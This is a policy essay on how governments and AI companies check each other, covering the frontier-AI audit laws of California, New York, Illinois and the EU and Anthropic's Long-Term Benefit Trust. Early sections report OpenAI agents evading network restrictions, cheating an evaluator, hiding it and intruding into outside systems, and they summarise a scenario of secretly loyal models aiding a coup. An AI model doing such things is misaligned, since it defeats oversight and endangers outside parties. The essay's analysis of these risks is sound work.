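# Checks between governments and AI companies: audits required by law and stewardship structures inside the company

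## What it means for a government and an AI company to check each other

Checks between governments and AI companies are the rules and institutions that let each side find out what the other is doing with advanced AI and, where necessary, stop it. Some are laws, such as those that require a company to publish its safety plans or undergo an outside audit. A company can create others itself, for example by refusing to let a government use its models for certain purposes, or by having a trust with no stake in its profits choose its directors.

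### Two dangers

A company can put other people's lives at risk without asking them. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) points out that private firms make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, including what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. An incident at OpenAI is a small-scale example. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

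A company can also gather power that nobody granted it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes one way this could happen. A chief executive whose workforce is mostly AI systems orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the chief executive. Those models pass the loyalty on to their successors, and eventually an army buys the secretly loyal models. This would take AI far more capable than anything available when Forethought published the scenario. The paper also names heads of state and military officials as likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

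A government starts from a stronger position than an AI company because it already has soldiers, police and prosecutors. The need for people to carry out orders has often restrained rulers, because people can refuse. A fully automated drone army might remove that restraint. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (the company behind the Claude models), gives this example in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He adds that US agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers, and that AI could work out the intimate details of every citizen's life from it. More subtly, a government could use its power over AI companies against those that criticise it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, but only with protection against political favouritism.

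Amodei concludes that it is unsafe to entrust such AI wholly to governments or wholly to companies, and that there must be "checks and balances on each". He is not neutral, since he runs one of these companies and offers its own trust as a model for others. Still, in January 2026 he called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

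### The four parts of a check

A working check has four parts: information about what the other party is doing, authority to act on it, independence from that party, and a consequence that party cannot ignore. Rosenbacke and colleagues derive almost the same list from theories of regulation and organisation, and add that all four are worthless if they come too late to change the decision. The list also fits the definition of accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens proposed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). By this definition, someone is accountable when they have to explain their conduct to a particular body that can ask questions and pass judgement, and when they may face consequences. Publishing information is not enough by this definition, because no particular body has to examine it.

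Bank examination shows how the parts of a check work together. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits at US banks and examines many of those banks itself. Under its *Basic Examination Concepts and Guidelines* (2025), examiners must have access to all of a bank's records and employees, and they gather information through a full on-site examination at least once a year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good health. They then rate the bank from 1 (strongest) to 5.

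A rating of 4 or 5 normally leads to formal action. The FDIC's *Formal Administrative Actions* (2016) describes the authority of the agency's board to remove a bank's officers, order the bank to stop a practice, or, in rare cases, end its deposit insurance. Many respected overseers lack comparable powers. Bovens notes that many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements, but only parliament can force a change.

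Two cases show what can happen when an overseer is not independent. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took millions in fees from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and both firms collapsed. The US aviation regulator let Boeing check its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite both cases, suggest testing any overseer by asking who can fire it and who pays the pension. Bank supervisors are paid by the state or from a levy on the industry, so no single bank can cut off their pay. The FDIC also tells its examiners to keep examinations free of political considerations. This different kind of independence matters a good deal when the overseer is itself part of a government.

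The supervision of Silicon Valley Bank lacked the last part, consequence. The bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory warnings outstanding, three times the average for its peers. The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own conduct and found that its supervisors had been slow to grasp how vulnerable the bank was, and had not done enough to make it quickly fix the problems they did identify. They had the power to go further. But a warning has little force when the recipient does not expect an order to follow, and the bank's managers seem to have been able to carry on without resolving theirs.

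Banks have legal protections against their examiners. Before the FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance against the bank's will, it must give notice and, if the bank contests the case, prove its allegations at a hearing. A bank that wins may recover its legal costs if the agency's position was not substantially justified. The protection is incomplete because temporary orders take effect at once, but the system is generally designed so that the government restrains the company within limits set by law.

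A company has much less power to check a government than a government has to check a company. It controls only its own product, which it can decline to sell or sell under a contract that limits its use. It may see little of what an agency does with a model on secret networks. Its independence is doubtful when the government is both a large customer and its regulator. Whether a refusal has any effect depends on how easily the government can buy elsewhere or retaliate, which Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon would test.

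### Who does the checking, and with what

Most of these checks apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Several US state laws define them as developers that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and place heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A board of directors oversees the company and appoints its chief executive. Stockholders normally elect the board, but at a few developers a trust or foundation, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses some or all of the directors.

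An outside auditor, often paid by the company, examines the company's claims and practices. A regulator is a government agency that supervises an industry under powers granted by the legislature, which writes and can repeal statutes. A state's attorney general, its chief law officer, sues companies that break state law. Courts settle disputes among all these parties and can rule against a government that exceeds its legal authority.

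The company wrote much of the material these bodies have to work with. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of risk. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily, but California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, made them compulsory for large developers. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains the law's rather unusual method, which is to let each company choose the standards in its framework and then require it to do what it wrote. A company may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within thirty days. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation for failures to report and for false or misleading statements.

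California can impose penalties on AI developers, though modest ones for companies this rich, but it relies largely on the developers' own reports for information. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits of some AI systems, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Illinois has since written an audit requirement into law.

An audit covers more than testing a model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish evaluation, which measures the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit, as they define it, does both against a stated standard and with deep access to non-public information. Testers might find out whether a model will help a user design a pathogen, while an auditor would also want to know whether the company ran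 the tests it claims to have run, how it makes safety decisions, how well it guards the model against theft, and what it does with models it never sells.

Brundage and colleagues argue that model tests alone cannot settle whether a developer's safety claims are true, because risk arises from software, hardware and management together, and can come from a model that no customer ever uses. The OpenAI incident supports this argument, since those agents were running in internal training and tests, where an outsider testing the company's public products would have had no reason to look. But access varies widely between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, based on how much a reader must still take on trust, and place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level.

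### Companies with a public purpose

Company law provides a different kind of restraint. Directors of an ordinary corporation in Delaware, whose law governs many large US companies, must ultimately serve the value of the stockholders' investment. A public benefit corporation is still a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its charter commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

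This duty is weaker than it sounds. Directors owe it to the company and its stockholders, and the public benefit clause gives outsiders no claim against them. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. Listing a very large company therefore makes it much easier for its stockholders to qualify. Someone injured by an AI model could not sue this way. The company must report on its public benefit to its stockholders every two years, but it need not report to the public unless its charter or bylaws require it.

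Directors also have wide discretion. The statute treats them as having done their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgement would approve it. The first ruling on how this works came in July 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026). A public benefit corporation had raised money on terms that would take two investors from about 25% of its stock to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued. Directors selling control of an ordinary corporation must seek the best price reasonably available, but the court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such single aim, because the statute requires them to balance several interests. It dismissed the claims.

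Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the decision as giving informed and disinterested boards significant protection and flexibility. That seems right. A board that gives up revenue for the sake of safety has a good defence, but presumably a board that gives up safety for the sake of revenue, after due deliberation, may have one too. The stockholders in this case complained mainly about money, so the ruling leaves open how a court would treat directors who had neglected the public purpose. The public benefit corporation form allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does very little to make them do so.

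### How binding is a voluntary promise?

The line between voluntary and legally binding restraints is blurry. If a chief executive promises something in a blog post, the company can usually drop it the next day with some embarrassment. Safety frameworks used to be about as easy to drop. In California, a large developer can still rewrite its framework, but it has to follow the current version and explain the change. A contract holds until the parties agree to change it or one of them finds a way out.

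Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust voluntarily, but once the company wrote the trustees' power to elect directors into its charter, that power became legally binding. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an account by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describes two ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and stockholders can amend it together, or a large enough supermajority of stockholders can amend it without the trustees' consent. The lawyers present the second route as a failsafe for investors, but it also means that stockholders could take away the trustees' power.

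Legislatures can repeal statutes, just as companies can change their own commitments. The strength of a commitment depends on who has to agree before it changes, how long that takes, and who can enforce it in the meantime. Amodei writes that a company following a fixed list of safety requirements could easily end up spending 95% of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. He says Anthropic has seen this problem in its own framework, which it could at least revise. This is a fair argument for flexibility, though a company that can easily improve a rule can also easily abandon it. Commitments can also become more binding over time. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks ran a clearing house that examined its own members and expelled those that failed. Rosenbacke and colleagues offer it as a precedent for AI, in which supervision began by agreement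 and later became law.

### Where opinion divides

People who take both dangers seriously disagree about which checks to rely on. Supporters of compulsory audits want the law to require independent examiners at frontier developers, because a company should not audit itself. Others would rely more on stewards inside the company, such as trustees who choose the directors and have no financial stake in the outcome. A third camp wants enforceable limits in both directions, so that a government can stop a reckless company and a company can refuse an abusive government. Critics of that view hold that elected government must have the final say, since voters can remove a government but not a company's board.

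## The case for audits required by law

A company that writes its own safety framework usually also decides which risks to test for and what result would count as dangerous, runs the tests, and judges whether it passed. Supporters of compulsory audits object to this even when the company is sincere, because the people judging the results work for a firm that wants to ship the product. If the framework is voluntary, the company can also drop it when it becomes expensive, which is when it matters most. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got past safeguards and entered outside systems, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, commented that policymakers increasingly do not want AI companies to grade their own safety.

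A legal requirement would also reach developers that would never volunteer for an audit. The New York legislature made this argument about disclosure in the findings of its RAISE Act, in the amended text from the New York State Senate (2026). It found that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all of them gave consistent and sufficient information, so disclosure had to be compulsory. The reasoning applies with more force to audits, because a careful company may well invite an auditor in, expecting a good report, while the careless companies that the public most needs to know about have every reason not to. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law, he warned that a handful of companies could otherwise escape accountability and leave ordinary people with the costs, the Daily Herald reported.

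Laws that only require disclosure partly address these complaints. California can already fine a large developer for a false statement about its safety practices, but without an auditor to check those practices directly, the attorney general would probably need a whistleblower or an accident to learn that the statement was false.

Legislators have nonetheless been reluctant to require audits. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) reports that New York's original audit clause raised concerns about cost and effectiveness. The cost objection looks weak for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The concern about effectiveness is better founded, because no frontier developer has yet undergone an audit required by state law, and the first will not begin before 2028.

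### The duties in California, New York and Europe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) set the pattern that New York and Illinois followed. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. Each requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Another law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), calls the result a de facto national standard, since the leading developers will operate in all three states.

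These laws cover only catastrophic risk. The New York and Illinois texts define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice would fall outside the definition.

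The original bill for New York's RAISE Act would have required developers to hire outside auditors and send the attorney general a report every year. Amendments removed this requirement before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the same week that a California working group on AI policy recommended third-party audits. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after negotiating further changes, which became law in March 2026. The version passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that they themselves judged to pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended text has no such ban.

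A large developer in New York must state in its report on a new model to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risk, but it may lawfully report that they took no part. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* makes the fair criticism that this leaves outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion.

In other respects RAISE is stricter than California's law. A framework in New York must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each required subject, whereas in California and Illinois it need only describe how the developer "approaches" them. New York also gives part of the responsibility for enforcement to a new office within its Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. The office can write rules, including new reporting requirements, and the department charges its costs to the large developers.

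The European Union has given its regulator much more power. Its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier duties on providers whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

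The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to the model, including its source code. It can also call on a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses the Commission access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are closer to bank examination than to a company audit, except that the Commission examines a provider when it has a reason to and need not do so every year.

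Developers can show that they comply with the European rules by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, but the Act's duties still bind the company, which gives supporters of legislation a clear example of what law adds to a voluntary code.

| Law | In force from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Yearly outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
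| California SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | 72 hours | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

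### How the Illinois audit will work

Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. Some of the law's details, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, are weaker than the word "audit" suggests.

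The audit applies only to frontier developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a large group cannot avoid the audit by putting its AI laboratory in a small subsidiary. But a start-up that had raised billions of dollars and sold almost nothing would be exempt, however capable its models were.

The law's framework and audit requirements begin on 1 January 2028. Its other duties, including transparency reports on new models and the duty to report incidents, begin on 1 January 2027. Summaries of the law disagree about these dates. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, dates the transparency reports from 2028. A large developer must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later.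 The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first audit reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but Illinois does not license auditors or approve the developer's choice. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Act also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could both audit a developer and sell it consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did with Enron before Enron collapsed.

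The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against theft, though a developer could presumably use them to make an unwelcome audit slow and difficult. The Act does not expressly mention interviews with employees or hands-on testing of a model. It is unclear whether an auditor with this kind of access could catch a developer determined to lie.

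In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. If the developer has materially departed from the requirements, the auditor must describe and explain the departure and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough power to do so. The auditor discloses its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the report.

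That section covers the framework itself, the reports on new models, the honesty of the developer's public statements about catastrophic risk, and the summaries of internal risks that the developer must send the state, normally every three months. A framework must deal with risks from models that the company uses only internally, including models that get round the company's oversight. In a case like OpenAI's, an auditor could therefore check whether the company had monitored its agents as it promised in its framework. The audit does not extend to the separate sections on incident reports and whistleblowers. It would also reveal little about what a federal agency does with a model it has bought, because the Act excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

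Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why. It must also keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

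State officials may never read that unredacted report. The developer has to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and if either office asks for more, the Act again provides for access "with redactions". A later clause exempts unredacted audit reports that the two offices hold from public-records requests. This suggests that the drafters expected officials to obtain some of them, perhaps because developers volunteered them or through a lawsuit, but the Act gives officials no express right to demand one. This is a serious gap, because Illinois officials will have to rely largely on a report redacted by the potential defendant when deciding whether to sue, whereas bank examiners can see all of a bank's records.

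Only the Illinois attorney general can seek penalties. A developer breaks the law if it fails to have the audit done or to follow its own framework, so a deviation the auditor describes could lead to a fine. But a bad report is not itself an offence, and the audit provisions don't let the state halt a model because of one.

### California's supply of auditors

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to hire one. The first, SB 813, concerns independent verification organizations, which are auditors the state has recognised for their demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria for recognition and work out how to suspend or remove an organization that falls short. Individuals, universities, nonprofits and companies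 can apply, according to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

To be recognized, an applicant must convince the agency that it is independent and has technical expertise. It can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the outcome, and the applicant cannot rely on that company for its operations or management. The agency must also convene working groups, including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, to help identify standards. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards, based on what California law requires, and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond those requirements.

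SB 813 explicitly allows developers to operate in California without engaging one of these organizations or undergoing an audit. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. The law does create one modest incentive, which might persuade a developer worried about lawsuits to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm that an AI system caused, having undergone an audit under a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

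The second law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers. Anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for twelve months after the audit, which would have done more to discourage them from using an audit to win a job with the company.

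Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day of California's deadline for publishing its criteria, and a year before its deadline for opening its registry, so the first Illinois audits may well happen without either. There is still a good case for California's approach, because if a state requires audits before there are enough competent auditors, developers will hire incompetent ones. MLex describes the two California laws as a first step that will probably lead to audit requirements later.

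In May, state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a New York bill that would combine the two approaches by requiring yearly outside verification (New York State Senate, 2026). Until 2029, a developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. After that, it could use only verifiers accredited by the state. Unlike in Illinois, officials could inspect the unredacted report on request.

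### How much would a fine hurt?

The fines are tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue. If Anthropic, for example, had revenue of $17 billion in a 92-day quarter, it would take in about $128,000 a minute. Illinois's maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation would equal roughly 8 minutes of revenue, and the $3 million maximum for a later violation would equal about 23 minutes. Illinois can also charge $1,000 a day for failing to file a basic disclosure statement, which would equal about half a second of revenue. For a developer just above the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine would equal about seventeen and a half hours of revenue.

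These figures could grow if there were several violations, but the Act does not say how to count them. If a developer skipped a promised test on ten models, a court might find one violation, with a maximum fine of $1 million, or ten, with a maximum of $28 million. Either fine would be small for Anthropic. By contrast, the European maximum is 3% of annual revenue, or eleven days' worth. For a company with revenue of $68 billion a year, four times the assumed quarter, that would be about $2 billion.

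A company deciding whether to obey will compare the fine with the cost of obeying, so comparing the fine with revenue can mislead. Hiring an auditor is probably cheap enough that few developers would refuse. They would be more tempted to disobey when the framework requires something expensive, such as delaying a release. On the same assumption, Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion in an average week. If a delay cost just 1% of that, or $13 million, it would cost more than four times the maximum fine for a repeat violation, and a company that cared only about money would release the model and pay the fine.

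Other pressures could make up some of the difference. The developer has to publish the audit report on its own website, where customers, insurers, journalists and rivals can read about any violations of its own rules. If its shares trade publicly, a report that contradicts what it told investors could lead to lawsuits for far more than $3 million. The Illinois Act does not let members of the public sue under it, but it leaves their other legal remedies in place, and an injured person's lawyer would surely want to read the audit.

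Employees are another source of pressure. Illinois bars developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety incidents for reporting a violation to the state, and requires developers to give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. An executive who wants to hide a broken promise from the auditor therefore has to worry that someone else who knows will report it. All these pressures depend on someone noticing the violation and caring about it, and heavy redaction would weaken most of them. They seem likely to work well on a company that sells itself as careful, but less well on one whose customers mainly want the most capable model.

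### The weak-framework objection

A critic could still object that the audit measures the wrong thing, because Illinois auditors will check a developer largely against a framework that the developer wrote. Suppose one company promises to run a particular test for biological risk before every release and to withhold any model that scores above a stated level. Another promises to consider biological risk by whatever methods it finds appropriate. The first company could easily fail its audit, but auditors would have little basis for failing the second. Because Illinois can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, the law also gives every developer a reason to write a vaguer one.

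This objection is largely right, though the Act sets a minimum. A company's framework has to cover ten subjects, including which thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, how it reduces the risks, how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and how it manages risks from internal use. A company that left one out would fail. As in California, the company also has to explain any material change publicly, so it cannot quietly weaken a promise just before an audit. But it could address all ten subjects and promise very little under each, especially when it only has to describe how it "approaches" them.

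The auditor can help a little by assessing internal controls in detail. The assessment might reveal that the person responsible for safety has no power to delay a release, even if the framework never promised that power. But the Act calls for recommendations on how to comply better, and an auditor who thought the thresholds themselves were reckless would have no clear duty to say so.

Gounardes's New York bill would deal with vagueness more directly. The verifier would have to identify where a framework needs more clarity and detail before anyone can properly judge compliance. It would also check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the verifier's findings. The verifier would probably criticize the company with the vague promise about biological risk, but would not criticize a company that promised in clear language to release its models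 whatever the tests showed. To catch the second company, someone other than the developer has to decide what a good framework contains.

The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Its AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks regardless of what they have promised in their own documents, and the Commission can judge whether they have done enough. California's working groups may eventually produce standards that auditors elsewhere could use. Dario Amodei's complaint that fixed requirements waste effort on the wrong risks applies to any such standard, and regulators do not yet know enough to write a long, detailed one. They could still write a short one that requires, for instance, every framework to include the results that would stop a release and the name of the person with the authority to stop it.

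Even without such a standard, an audit against the company's own framework has some value, because a strong framework does little good if nobody knows whether the company follows it. If the framework is weak, it is at least public, so legislators can compare it with those of the company's rivals.

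## The case for stewards inside the company

An Illinois auditor will examine a developer once a year and report mostly on what the company has already done. Between audits, the company will decide whether to begin a large training run, whether to let a new model work unsupervised on company systems, and whether to hold back a product when a rival has just released a similar one. Supporters of stewardship structures want people with no stake in the profits to have a say before the company makes these decisions.

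A steward can question a plan before the company carries it out, and can act on dangers that legislators did not foresee. If a company found that its chatbot was making millions of lonely people more isolated, its board could order a change that week. The New York and Illinois laws would be of little use, because they cover only catastrophic risk, and amending them could take years.

Stewards can also replace the people in charge. A fine leaves the same executives running the company, and for the largest developers it amounts to minutes of revenue. Stewards who choose the directors can, through them, remove the chief executive, a penalty the executive cannot pass on to the stockholders.

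Supporters add that stewards keep their seats when the government changes, whereas a new legislature can repeal an audit law and a new attorney general can decline to enforce it. Among Anthropic's stewards, one trustee once advised Senator John McCain and one director worked in Donald Trump's White House, but no election can remove either of them.

### What public benefit status does for a cautious board

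In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic starts its argument for the trust from a gap in company law: public benefit status lets directors weigh the public interest against profit, but does not make them accountable to the public.

The permission is useful if, for example, the directors delay a model for three months to fix a safety problem and the company loses billions of dollars in sales. They can defend the delay as a service to the public, without having to argue that caution will make more money in the end. Investors can still sue, but directors who had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest would very probably win. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of reporting by TechCrunch, therefore slightly overstates the protection when it says the board is protected from lawsuits by angry investors.

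If the directors release the model despite the problem, only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue them for neglecting the public benefit. Anthropic's listing made such a holding far cheaper. Before the listing, the 2% minimum would have meant about $30 billion worth of stock at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough (about 24,100 shares at the offer price of $83), which a charity worried about AI could afford.

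It would probably lose, though, because the statute gives informed and disinterested directors wide discretion. Directors who read the safety team's warning, discussed it for an hour and released the model anyway might well be protected. Under the Delaware Code, owning the company's stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so even directors who stood to profit from the release could count as disinterested. The charity would probably get little help from other stockholders, since most of them bought their shares to make money.

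The purpose is also broad enough to justify almost any decision. A board could argue that humanity's long-term benefit requires delay, or requires releasing a model before a less careful rival does. Companies can rewrite their purposes too. Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic's 2021 charter committed it to AI for "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", wording that later versions replaced. The current reference to long-term benefit arguably suits a safety-minded company better, but directors now answer to a different standard from the one the founders first wrote.

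Anthropic reports more often and more openly than Delaware requires. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is public, and the company plans to publish one every year. The report measures progress towards five goals, one of which is that the technical problems of AI safety are solved. The trust contributes a closing commentary, but the company makes the assessment itself. A reader who disagrees with the assessment has no legal means of making the directors act. Anthropic's answer is a group of trustees who can replace the directors.

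### Who the trustees are and what they can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, the trustees look after property for particular people, such as someone's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim instead, so it has no beneficiaries who can sue. According to Morley and colleagues, the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. They do not include members of the public, whose interests the trustees are supposed to protect, among those who can enforce it.

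The trust has seats for five trustees, and four were filled when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names them:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve
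- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026

Anthropic says that trustees hold no equity in the company, which removes the most obvious reason to put revenue before safety. Their lack of equity does not make them experts in AI safety, the first kind of expertise Anthropic says it wants the trust to have. After a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair given the four careers described above. Trustees can hire or consult specialists, but they need to know enough about AI safety to ask the right questions.

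A majority of existing trustees appoints each new one after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to the final prospectus, as reported by Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. An investor therefore cannot appoint allies to the trust. But a trustee who annoys the others could be gone within a year, and the trustees may keep choosing people who agree with them.

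Anthropic's founders also helped to choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, admires the structure as an experiment but calls it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He suggests that the founders' involvement could have helped to preserve the company's mission, or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

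The trustees' main power is to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. They also advise the board and the company's leaders, and the charter entitles them to advance notice of certain major actions. Under the charter in force just before the listing, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

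It is less clear how much the trustees can stop. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic, in its filing, expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees block decisions only through the directors they elect, who can vote against a plan and can lose their seats if they don't.

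The claim that stewards see decisions before the company makes them is therefore stronger for directors than for trustees. At the time of the filing, the board's safety and risk committee consisted of two directors elected by the trust, Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and former White House official Chris Liddell. Even directors might hear about a release late. Frazier saw no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring management to let the board decide whether to release a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

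### Who votes on what

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to the company's profits from the right to run it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary filing of 26 October, gives most of the terms below. The percentages apply to the general vote, which elects three directors and decides ordinary stockholder proposals.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to profits |
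|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all Class A stock | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |

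The founders and the trustees can together elect the whole board. The founders' 50.1% of the vote does not shrink when the company issues more stock or when they sell or give away their own shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that they could give away 98% and still keep their say over the controlling vote.

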